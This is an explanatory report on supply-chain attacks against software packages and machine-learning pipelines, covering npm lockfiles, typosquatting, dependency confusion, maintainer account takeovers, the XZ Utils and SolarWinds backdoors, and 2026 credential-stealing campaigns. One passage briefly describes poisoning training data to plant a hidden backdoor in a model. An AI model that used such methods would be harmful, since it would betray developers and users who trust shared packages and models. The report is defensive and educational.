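# Supply-chain attacks on software and machine-learning pipelines, and the strategic choices of attackers and defenders

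## What is a supply-chain attack?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they already trust, such as a software package, a build service, a model file or a dataset. The attacker compromises a supplier or something it supplies, and the victims let the attack in when they install, download or update the product as usual. The best-known case involved SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion product helps organisations manage their computer networks. Intruders broke into the servers used to build Orion and inserted hidden code, which customers then received in a routine update. The security firm FireEye discovered the code in December 2020. According to CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, the code spread to many customers, and the intruders then selected a few of them for further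 attack.

Nearly all software contains code written by people outside the firm whose name is on it. Following one small program from its authors to a user is the easiest way to see where an attacker can interfere.

### An application, from source code to a user's machine

Two programmers at a small firm might make a weather app in JavaScript by writing a few thousand lines themselves and using packages for routine tasks, such as fetching data from the web or formatting dates. A package is a published unit of reusable code, released in numbered versions. A package that other software needs is a dependency of that software. The programmers would download their packages from a registry, a public service that hosts them. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which GitHub owns, and the main one for Python is PyPI. Each package has one or more maintainers, who have the authority to change the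 project and publish its releases. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the firm has usually never met them.

When the programmers finish a new version, a build pipeline (often called CI/CD) runs the automated steps that test, build and publish it. The pipeline typically runs on a cloud company's machines and fetches the dependencies again from the registry. To publish, it needs a credential, a secret or short-lived token that lets its holder release a version under the project's name. The registry can't easily distinguish a thief who has a valid credential from the maintainer. Some pipelines also attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced the artefact. An artefact is anything a pipeline produces and passes on, such as a package, container image, model file or dataset. A user who clicks "update" sees only the firm's name.

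The firm controls its own source code and pipeline settings. Maintainers control what goes into the dependencies, and the registry controls which file it serves under which name. The cloud company controls the build machines, and the user decides only whether to install the software.

### Who receives a bad release, and when

An application's dependencies have dependencies of their own, which are called transitive. The weather app's programmers chose perhaps a dozen packages, but most of what ends up in the app is transitive, and they probably could not name the people behind it. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this nesting by defining the supply chain recursively, so that an application's chain includes the chains of all its dependencies. The paper cites an earlier study's estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79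 transitive packages and 39 maintainers.

Whether a malicious release of one of those packages reaches the app depends first on version ranges. npm recommends a numbering scheme in which the third number goes up for a bug fix, the middle number for a new feature and the first number for a change that breaks existing uses. A project can state which updates it will take. The range ~1.0.4 accepts 1.0.5 but not 1.1.0, while ^1.0.4 also accepts 1.1.0 but not 2.0.0. When a programmer adds a package, npm by default records a range rather than an exact version. The publisher chooses each release's version number, so an attacker who holds a publishing credential can label a malicious release as a bug fix, and it will fall inside both kinds of range.

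A lockfile narrows this. This project file records the exact version of every package in the tree, including transitive ones, and a hash that serves as a fingerprint of each package's contents. npm installs exactly those versions as long as they still fit the ranges.

Suppose the weather app accepts any 1.x version of a date-formatting package from 1.4.0 up, and its lockfile records 1.4.2. An attacker publishes a malicious 1.4.3 at noon on Monday, and the registry takes it down at three o'clock.

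- The weather app's pipeline runs at one o'clock, follows the lockfile and installs 1.4.2. Nothing happens.
- Another firm starts a new project at one o'clock. It has no lockfile yet, so it gets the newest version in range, which is 1.4.3.
- A third firm has a lockfile, but a programmer there refreshes the dependencies at two o'clock. The lockfile now records 1.4.3 and its hash, and the firm's next build installs the malicious version because the lockfile calls for it.

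A lockfile controls when a project takes a new version, but it doesn't check whether that version is safe. The hash reveals whether someone has swapped the file since the hash was recorded, but it still matches if the release was malicious from the start. A cooldown is a deliberate waiting period before a project installs a newly published version. A one-day cooldown would have kept all three firms from installing 1.4.3.

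If the lockfile doesn't match the version ranges, npm's ordinary install command resolves new versions and rewrites the lockfile. For build pipelines, npm offers a stricter command that stops with an error and never changes the file. A lockfile applies only at the root of the project being installed. The date package's maintainers may keep a lockfile for their own development, but it has no effect when the weather app installs their package. npm used to honour a publishable variant of the lockfile, but its *package-lock.json* documentation states that version 12 ignores that too. Each application's developers therefore determine, knowingly or not, how new the versions in its whole dependency tree will be.

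Install scripts let a malicious release do harm during installation. They are small programs that a package runs as it is installed, for example to compile a component for the user's machine. For years npm ran them automatically for every package in the dependency tree, so a malicious release could act on a programmer's laptop or a build server within seconds of being downloaded, before anyone had started the app. Build servers are good targets because they often hold publishing credentials.

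That default has now changed. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June that install scripts from dependencies would stay off until the project explicitly allows them, with approvals listed in a file the team shares. Version 12 also stops fetching dependencies from code repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the project opts in. It became the standard download in July, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). An unreviewed script now produces a warning, or a failed install if the team has chosen the strict setting. This is an improvement, but blocking a package's install script does not stop the package's ordinary code, which runs when the app calls it. Projects on older versions of npm also keep the old behaviour.

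### A model, from collected data to deployment

Now the firm wants the app to recognise types of cloud in users' photographs. It needs a trained model, which it gets through the same kind of supply chain, but with different suppliers.

The programmers collect pictures from public websites and add a labelled dataset from a model hub, a public service that hosts trained models and datasets; Hugging Face is the largest. Training a model from scratch would cost too much, so they also download a general image model from the hub. The download consists mainly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. They train the model further on cloud pictures, using Python packages from PyPI that have their own version ranges and transitive dependencies. This produces a new file of weights, which they test on pictures held back from training and then store. The build pipeline puts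 the file on the server that answers the app.

Here the owners of the websites control the pictures, and whoever assembled the dataset controls the labels. The uploader of the base model controls its weights, and the hub controls which file each name points to. The firm controls the further training and the tests. An attacker near the start of the chain might try data poisoning, placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. One possible aim is to create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

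Given enough time, a programmer can check a suspicious package by reading its code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and predict what it will do in every case. The firm therefore relies on tests and the uploader's reputation, which leaves it more exposed to the model's supplier than to the suppliers of the rest of the app.

### Deliberate corruption, not accident

A supply-chain attack is the deliberate corruption of a trusted supplier or artefact to reach those who depend on it. Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2024) divide it into four stages in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The attacker compromises a weak point in the chain, alters something there, lets the alteration spread downstream, and exploits it against the targets. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders compromised the build infrastructure and inserted code, which the update carried to customers. They then used the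 code against the customers they cared about.

Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the free Java logging package Log4j, falls outside the definition because nobody planted it. The flaw was disclosed in December 2021. Log4j interpreted certain expressions in the text it recorded, so an attacker who got the right text into a log could make the server fetch and run outside code. The package was in a vast number of products, often as a transitive dependency, and many firms did not know they had it. The consequences resembled those of a supply-chain attack, and people often list Log4Shell as one. However, attackers only found and used the flaw, which is the last of Okafor and colleagues' four stages, and on their account the attacker must also have introduced the change upstream.

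ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts the same attacks but uses a different test, which requires one attack on a supplier and a second on its customer. For example, attackers spent three years breaking into organisations that ran outdated copies of monitoring software made by the French company Centreon. ENISA does not count this as a supply-chain attack because the attackers never compromised Centreon itself.

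The distinction between an accidental flaw and a malicious release matters because the remedies conflict. The best response to an accidental flaw is to install the corrected version at once, but if the newest version is malicious, installing it at once is what exposes the victim to the attack. Outsiders can't always easily tell the two apart. ENISA mentions flaws that people first took for deliberate sabotage but that turned out to be honest mistakes, and a patient attacker would want sabotage to be taken for an honest mistake.

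Agencies disagree about whether look-alike packages count as supply-chain attacks. In 2018 researchers found 12 malicious packages on PyPI with names such as "diango", meant to catch programmers who wanted the popular package Django. CISA defines a software supply-chain attack as the infiltration of a vendor's network, yet it includes this case among its examples. ENISA leaves such cases out because the attacker compromised no existing package or registry. CISA's examples are a better guide here than either agency's definition, because a programmer who mistypes a name still trusts the registry and runs the attacker's code through the normal install process. Attacks that use imitation to gain trust should therefore count as supply-chain attacks.

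The choice also affects the statistics. ENISA attributed about half of the 24 attacks it confirmed between January 2020 and early July 2021 to well-known, well-resourced hacking groups. Excluding packages with misspelt names, which almost anyone can upload, makes the typical attacker look more capable.

### The parties and their choices

Attackers choose whom to compromise and how to use the access they gain. In the 24 cases ENISA studied, they were after customers' data in 58% and money in 8%.

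Maintainers choose how carefully to guard their credentials and whose contributions to accept. The second choice is getting harder. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMS* that AI coding agents now submit changes at scale, and that a maintainer may see the finished change but none of the steps that led to it.

Registries and model hubs set the rules for everyone who publishes or installs, as GitHub did with install scripts.

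Firms that build on others' work choose how much to check and how quickly to update, but CISA notes that organisations rarely control their whole supply chain and cannot compel the others in it to act promptly. They also may not learn what went wrong. In 66% of ENISA's cases, the supplier did not know, or did not disclose, how the attacker had got in. Economists use the term "interdependent security" for situations in which one party's risk depends on the protection others buy. End users have the fewest choices and the least information.

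Game theory is a natural tool here because each party's best move depends on what the others do. In the smallest useful example, a defender chooses whether to inspect a new release before installing it, and an attacker chooses whether to attack. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the defender's first.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender inspects** | −2, −4 | −2, 0 |
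| **Defender does not inspect** | −10, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each number is a payoff, the value of an outcome to a player. The defender loses 2 by inspecting and 10 from a successful attack, while the attacker gains 6 from a successful attack and loses 4 from a failed one. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. The defender's best response is to inspect if the attacker attacks, and not to inspect otherwise. The attacker's is to hold off if the defender inspects, and to attack otherwise. No cell of the table is therefore stable, because one player would always gain by switching. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, and here it exists only if both players act unpredictably. The defender inspects 60% of the time, which makes the attacker's average payoff from attacking zero (0.6 × −4 + 0.4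 × 6 = 0). The attacker attacks 20% of the time, so the defender loses an average of 2 whether or not they inspect. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other observes and responds. If the defender visibly commits to inspecting slightly more than 60% of releases, the attacker does best to hold off, and the defender's average loss falls from 2 to about 1.2. Registries are often in this position because they have to publish their rules. GitHub, for example, described npm 12's new defaults a month before the release, in an announcement that attackers could also read.

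## How does malicious code get into a trusted package?

An attacker can upload a new malicious package and get people to install it by mistake, or corrupt a package they already use. Uploading is easy because anyone can open a registry account, but a new package starts with no users. Corrupting an established package gives the attacker access to all its users, but first requires fooling a maintainer or breaking into a computer. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) arranges the known methods as a tree. The branch for corrupting existing packages is by far the largest, because every project has source code, accounts, build machines and download servers that an attacker could target.

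### Confusion over names

Typosquatting means publishing a malicious package under a name that people may type or choose by mistake, such as "diango", which imitated Django. It works because an install command contains little more than a name, and the registry returns whichever package holds that name. Ladisa and colleagues list variations that include reordering the words in a name, changing its hyphens, and borrowing a company's name, as in "twilio-npm". None of them requires access to the real project.

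*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) found typosquatting in 61% of 174 malicious packages, and the typical fake name was one character away from the real one. One such package, "jeilyfish", imitated a Python package called jellyfish and stole the keys that programmers use to log in to servers. It was uploaded to PyPI in December 2018. Almost a year later, a second fake appeared, "python3-dateutil", which contained no malicious code of its own but listed jeilyfish as a dependency. PyPI deleted both in December 2019 after a report.

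Unlike typosquatting, dependency confusion works even when the programmer types everything correctly, because it exploits the way package managers choose between sources. Suppose the firm with the weather app keeps a private package called cloud-labels on its own server, and its build pipeline looks for packages both there and on the public registry. An attacker who learns the name can register cloud-labels on the public registry. The package manager then finds two packages with the same name and may well pick the public one, often because the attacker has given it a higher version number.

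The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this in 2021. He and a colleague, Justin Gardner, noticed that a dependency list from one of PayPal's internal applications included package names that did not exist on npm. Birsan registered those names there, with code that reported only basic facts such as the machine's name, the user's name and the installation path. He then did the same to other companies, with their permission. According to the security firm Duo, he got into more than 35 of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards. Most of these companies had over a thousand employees, probably because large firms write more private packages. The names were not hard to find, since many companies had left them in the JavaScript files on their public websites.

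Microsoft called the problem a design flaw in package managers that only users could fix, by changing their settings. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body that catalogues supply-chain attacks, judged the cause closest to "Negligence" in *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, but allowed that the build tools might share the blame. "Design flaw" seems the fairer description, because the same settings had left dozens of companies with large security teams vulnerable. TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks* cited a count of more than 275 copycat packages on npm within a week.

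A more harmful case in December 2022 involved PyTorch, a widely used library for building machine-learning models. Its developers offer an experimental "nightly" build from their own package index. That build needed a package called torchtriton, which they hosted on the same index but had not registered on PyPI. A stranger registered a package with that name on PyPI. Python's installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who used it to install the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the stranger's version.

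PyTorch explained the next day that the fake torchtriton collected login keys, system settings and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It did so only when a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, and users of the stable releases were safe. PyTorch's developers learned of the fake on the afternoon of 30 December, switched to a dependency with a new name and registered a placeholder on PyPI. They published no count of victims and did not say who had alerted them. Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, notes that the uploader denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. The denial is hard to believe, because Birsan had proved the same point without taking private keys, collecting little more than a machine's name.

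### Takeover of a maintainer's account

People who install an established package trust whoever can publish under its name, and an attacker can get that power by stealing a maintainer's login. On 8 September 2025 this happened to Josh Junon, who helped maintain chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. An email that appeared to come from npm told him to reset his two-factor authentication and led him to a fake npm website, where he entered his details, including a one-time code. One-time codes don't verify the website they are entered on, so the attackers were able to log in as him. They added malicious code to at least 18 packages, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported that day.

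The code ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments. When it ran on servers, it called a browser function that some of them lacked, and builds failed. The security firm Aikido detected the attack within five minutes of the first malicious release, according to a timeline from Check Point, another security company. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, alerted Junon in a public message on the social network Bluesky. Junon confirmed the attack there and said the email had "looked very legitimate"; fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* reproduces his reply.

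Reports differ on how long the malicious versions stayed up. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* puts the exposure at about two hours, but in Check Point's timeline, npm began removing them only that evening, and at least one package was still malicious the next day.

Together, the packages are normally downloaded about 2.6 billion times a week. Aikido cites an estimate that the malicious versions were downloaded about 2.6 million times. If downloads arrive evenly through the week, there would be about 31 million in a two-hour window, so roughly one in twelve of the downloads in that window fetched a malicious version, or fewer if the window was longer. The others presumably came from projects whose lockfiles still pointed to older releases. Even so, Wiz found the malicious code in about 10% of the cloud environments it monitors. Few of those would have lost anything, since the code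 stole only from people making cryptocurrency payments in a browser.

The attack on axios, a package for sending web requests with about 100 million downloads a week, took much more preparation. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a public security mailing list, reproduces an account published by the package's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company approached Saayman and invited him to a workspace on Slack, a messaging service. The workspace had the company's branding, plausible channels, and fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. Saayman then joined a video meeting that appeared to include several people. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed what he thought was an update for the meeting software. It was a remote access trojan,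 a program that lets an outsider control the machine, and the attackers used it to obtain his npm credentials.

On 30 March 2026 the attackers published a new package, plain-crypto-js. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), of the monitoring company Datadog, describes it as a typosquat of the legitimate crypto-js, so the name was meant to fool anyone who glanced at the dependency list. At 00:21 UTC the next morning they released axios 1.14.1, and about forty minutes later 0.30.4. Both were numbered as bug fixes, and together they covered projects on the current and old release series. Each differed from a legitimate release by depending on plain-crypto-js, whose install script downloaded another remote access trojan, with versions for macOS, Windows and Linux, and then deleted itself. The defaults that npm adopted that summer would have blocked the script.

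Outsiders noticed the attack at around 01:00, and users filed public warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. At 01:38 another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first release. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google's analysts attributed the attack to a suspected North Korean group they call UNC1069 and described its motive as financial.

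Estimates of the attack's reach vary by source. *axios npm Compromise*, by the security company Huntress, reports that at least 135 machines contacted the attackers' server. That count includes only machines Huntress monitors. *North Korean hackers implicated in major supply chain attack* (2026), from the news site Axios, which is unrelated to the package, reported that Wiz had found the malicious versions in roughly 3% of the environments it scanned. But Wiz's own *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* gives the figure as 3% of "affected environments", which is presumably a smaller group.

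Both thefts began when a person deceived a maintainer. Other attackers have automated the next step with malware that uses each stolen credential to infect more packages.

### Trust won over time

A patient attacker can ask for a maintainer's authority instead of stealing it. In 2018 a stranger asked the developer of event-stream, an npm package for handling streams of data, to hand over its maintenance, and the developer agreed. At the time, about 1,600 other packages used event-stream, and it had 1.5 million downloads a week. Its users had trusted the old maintainer, and their tools didn't alert them to the change.

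The new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, whose malicious part was encrypted. Ohm and colleagues explain that the decryption key was the short description of one particular package, so the code could be read only when that package was using it. The target was Copay, an application for storing bitcoin, and the code checked how much money a wallet held before acting. Most people who downloaded event-stream were in no danger, and tests run anywhere else would not have revealed the attack. Its discovery in November 2018 was partly luck, because the code relied on an outdated encryption function that produced a warning in unrelated software, and programmers traced the warning to its source.

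The attack on XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools present on almost every Linux system, took more than two years. Lasse Collin had maintained the tools for years as an unpaid hobby project.

- In October 2021 an account named Jia Tan sent its first patch to the project, a small and harmless one. Many useful contributions followed.
- In spring 2022 other accounts, with little history elsewhere, began to complain on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to add a maintainer. Collin replied that his mental health had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role.
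- By January 2023 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release.
- On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March and fixed errors that the backdoor had caused.
- On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, described the backdoor on the mailing list where details of the axios attack would later appear.

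The backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected servers through SSH, the standard tool for remote login. Its main part was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted it during the build was only in the release archives, so a volunteer who read the repository would not have seen that script.

Freund found the attack by accident. While measuring a database's performance, he noticed that SSH was using too much processor time and that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then the malicious versions had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, such as Debian's development branches and pre-release builds of Fedora. The stable editions that most servers run had not yet adopted them, but probably would have if he had found the attack a few months later.

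The pressure on Collin is the most worrying part of this story for other projects. Ladisa and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that even heavily used projects get little money or help, which leaves their maintainers more open to manipulation. An overworked volunteer has good reason to welcome a competent helper, and Jia Tan was one for more than two years. Checking each patch for malice would not have helped much, because nearly all of them were legitimate.

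### Tampering on the build server

Reading the source code protects users only if the product they receive was made from that code. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the company's Orion software while it was being built. They entered the company's network in September 2019 and spent that autumn testing whether they could insert harmless changes into Orion. They then placed a program on the server that built Orion. Analysts at the security firm CrowdStrike later worked out that this program replaced one source file with an altered copy when a build began and restored the original when the build ended. SolarWinds' programmers could inspect their source code before and after a build and find nothing wrong.

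SolarWinds then signed the finished product, as it did every release. A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The intruders had made their change before the signing, so the signature was valid and covered the malicious code too. Customers began receiving the update in March 2020. Once installed, the hidden code lay dormant for up to two weeks before it contacted the intruders, which made it harder to connect any odd behaviour with the update.

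Nobody outside the operation noticed the attack for about nine months. FireEye, which used Orion, discovered it while investigating a breach of its own network. The investigation began after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the infected version. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders went on to exploit, fewer than one in a hundred of those customers.

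Ohm and colleagues mention a case that preceded SolarWinds. In 2017, the official website of CCleaner, a maintenance tool for Windows, offered a malicious version for over a month, and people downloaded it about 2.3 million times. Ladisa and colleagues note that build tampering reaches fewer people than a change to the source, because users who build the software themselves are not affected. But malicious code is much harder to find in a finished program than in readable source, which helps the attacker. Programmers also seem to think about build tampering less than other methods. When Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 134 developers in autumn 2021, almost a year after the SolarWinds news, 64% knew that attackers could inject code during a build, the lowest figure for any method in the survey, while 90% knew about malicious packages written from scratch.

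### What the catalogues count

Published totals for supply-chain attacks can differ by orders of magnitude, largely because they count different things. Ladisa and colleagues, who count methods, reviewed 183 scientific works, along with blog posts and incident reports, and identified a tree of 107 distinct ways to get malicious code into an open-source project. An earlier tree by Ohm and colleagues had only 19. The increase reflects wider reading and finer distinctions more than new inventions by attackers. Some of the 107 are methods that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal is known to have used. The abstract of the 107-method paper links them to 94 "real-world incidents", but its text describes the same 94 as attacks or vulnerabilities, so 94 is not a count of attacks alone. A follow-up, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), presents an online tool for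 exploring and extending the tree.

Ohm and colleagues searched a vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs in the summer of 2019, with an update in January 2020, and found 469 malicious packages, excluding 59 that researchers had published as demonstrations. Registries delete such packages, so the team searched mirrors and archives for copies and recovered 174. They caution that this collection leans heavily towards npm, but npm's share of the original list was even larger. The team recovered 90% of the malicious Ruby packages they knew of but only 29% of those from npm, so Ruby makes up 21% of the collection against 9% of the original list. Their percentages, including the 61% for typosquatting, therefore describe the packages that happened to survive in mirrors and archives. The newest package in the collection dates from November 2019, before most of the attacks described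 above.

The number of malicious packages is a poor guide to the number of attackers, and a sudden rise may mean only that someone has written a script. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 157 of the 174 packages fell into 21 groups that shared code or depended on one another. If the remaining 17 were unconnected, the whole collection came from about 38 separate efforts. The largest group had 36 packages, which one author uploaded in two bursts of 15 and 30 minutes. About 275 imitations of Birsan's work appeared on npm in one week, nearly three quarters as many as the 374 malicious npm packages that the team had found for a four-year period.

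A count of malicious packages is a poor guide to the number of victims. A look-alike package reaches only people who make a particular mistake, so most of them probably reach very few. Download figures don't show how many, because mirrors and security scanners fetch new packages automatically. By contrast, the axios attack would add just three packages or versions to the count, and SolarWinds would add none, since Orion was a commercial product that customers got directly from its maker.

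The time a malicious package stays online can also be a misleading measure of the harm it does. The packages in Ohm and colleagues' collection were available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them, whereas axios was malicious for less than three hours. Detection has improved since 2019, but much of the gap is probably due to axios's popularity, because security firms watch the most popular packages closely and thousands of users run into any fault at once. The longest-lived package in the collection lasted 1,216 days. Its author had taken over an abandoned project, which may have had hardly any users left to notice the attack or be harmed by it.

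## How did stolen credentials carry attacks from project to project in 2026?

A build pipeline often holds keys to cloud accounts and code repositories as well as its publishing credential, and it runs a lot of code written by outsiders. If any of that code is malicious, it can copy the credentials and send them to an attacker, who then releases a malicious version of whatever the pipeline publishes. Other pipelines install that version and lose their own credentials in turn. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this cycle and predicts that it will continue for as long as it yields more credentials.

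Whether the cycle grows depends on how many new projects the attacker gains from each compromised one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 pipelines install a malicious release, and one in 5,000 of them holds a credential for a package of similar popularity. The attacker gains two projects from the first, four from those two, and so on. If the owners cancel three-quarters of the stolen credentials before the attacker uses them, each compromised project leads to half a new one on average, and the attack dies out. Replacing credentials, which security teams call "rotation", protects a project only once the old ones have stopped working.

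Two earlier attacks had shown how this could happen. In December 2024 an attacker got into the build pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images, by opening a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit. The malicious releases mined cryptocurrency. The maintainers removed them, but more followed within days because the attacker still had a publishing credential that nobody had revoked. Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared in September 2025. On each machine it reached, it looked for npm credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the owner's other packages. It spread to hundreds of packages without its author having to choose them.

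### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it in their build pipelines. On 1 March 2026 Aqua disclosed that attackers had compromised Trivy. Aqua replaced its credentials over a few days. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), it said that an attacker with one working token could have used it to copy the new credentials as they appeared. Aqua did not claim proof that this had happened, but it blamed the next attack on its incomplete clean-up.

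On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the group also moved the version labels on Trivy's ready-made step for GitHub's build service. Pipelines that used those labels then received the malicious code, even if their owners had changed nothing. On 23 March, TeamPCP compromised tools from the security company Checkmarx. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs said the group chose its targets deliberately, because security tools tend to run where there are valuable credentials.

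The group's next target was LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. On 24 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Both collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

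In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced the theft to Trivy, a scanner that their pipeline installed without specifying a version. All the pipeline's steps ran in one environment that contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, so a malicious scanner could read credentials that only the publishing step needed.

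There is some evidence against this explanation. *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, by the security firm BoostSecurity, reports that every run it sampled from the pipeline's logs for 19 to 24 March had installed the previous, clean version of Trivy. The sample may have missed a run that installed the compromised version, and PyPI, which worked with the maintainers after the attack, also names Trivy as the source. Trivy is still the most likely route, but the link is less certain than most accounts suggest.

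Accounts also differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count much better. Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700. Over PyPI's window it is about 780 a minute, a little under half the normal rate, and PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically. The share was closer to one in twelve in the attack on chalk and debug the previous September. Lockfiles probably explain much of the difference, since npm creates one by default and Python's standard installer does not.

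The attack might have lasted longer if TeamPCP had tested its code. The malware ran whenever Python started and also started Python itself, so each copy launched another until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a research scientist whose machine was affected, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

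### What the thieves collected

In August the security firm Hudson Rock obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack. Help Net Security reported in *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) that the archive contained 433,909 files, including copies the malware had made of data on build machines. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of these copies to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations.

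CloudSEK stressed that its number describes exposure, not confirmed breaches. Analysts reconstructed it from names and addresses in the stolen files, and finding a company's credential in a file does not show that anyone used it. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock were also probably counting the same stolen files, so their estimates support each other less than they seem to. Help Net Security describes CloudSEK's dataset as separate, but it had about 434,000 files, almost exactly as many as Hudson Rock's.

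Matching a file to its owner can be difficult too. One set of files included the email address of a programmer at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but server names in the same files pointed to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other files contained working details such as database passwords but nothing to identify the organisation they came from. The true number of exposed organisations could therefore exceed 2,500, and some of them cannot tell from the archive that they are in it.

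The day after the LiteLLM attack, FBI official Brett Leatherman predicted that the stolen credentials would lead to further break-ins and extortion within weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, suffered both in May, though its credentials leaked in an attack after the one on LiteLLM.

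### An outsider's pull request at TanStack

The security company Socket dates the start of that campaign to 29 April. The attackers called it "Mini Shai-Hulud", and heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket suspected TeamPCP. Early targets included npm packages related to the business-software company SAP. On 11 May the campaign reached TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building web applications, one of which is downloaded about 12.7 million times a week.

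The attacker copied one of TanStack's public repositories, prepared a malicious change and submitted it as a pull request, which required no password or token from any TanStack maintainer. A project can have its build service test pull requests automatically, but it should give an outsider's code very little authority. One of TanStack's automated jobs instead ran with the project's own authority. GitHub has a setting that allows this, and PyPI advises projects to avoid it because it is so hard to use safely.

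TanStack's pull-request job did not publish packages, so the attacker had to reach the release job, which did. The two jobs shared a cache, which pipelines use to keep files from earlier runs so they don't have to fetch or build them again. The attacker's code left altered files in the cache. When the release job next ran, it loaded those files and ran the attacker's code.

TanStack had already stopped using the kind of long-lived credential that LiteLLM lost in March. Its release job got a short-lived token each time it ran, after GitHub confirmed the job's identity to npm. Trusted publishing, as this is called, leaves no permanent credential in the pipeline to steal. But the token has to exist while the job is running, and the attacker's code took it from the machine's memory and used it at once. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account of the attack, confirms that nobody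 stole a stored npm token.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware made the project's tests fail, so the pipeline skipped its normal publishing step, but the security company Strobes explains that by then the malware had published the packages itself. The packages carried valid provenance attestations because they had come from TanStack's release pipeline.

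An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. TanStack had no alert of its own. Within the hour, its maintainers had marked the malicious versions as deprecated, which warns users but does not prevent installation. They could not remove the versions because npm does not let maintainers remove a version that other packages depend on. The rule prevents dependencies from disappearing, but here it kept malicious files available for hours, as the news site devtake noted, until npm's staff deleted them that evening.

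Meanwhile the malware had spread to at least 169 packages, with 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI, according to a 12 May count given in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). The affected packages included 65 from the automation company UiPath and the official packages of Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. Counts varied between security firms and were still rising, but on these figures the number of affected packages had roughly quadrupled from TanStack's 42 in about a day.

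### How Grafana Labs missed one credential

The malicious code ran on Grafana Labs' build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May and leaked credentials. The company noticed this and replaced every credential it believed was affected, but it missed one that belonged to an automated account used for software delivery. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

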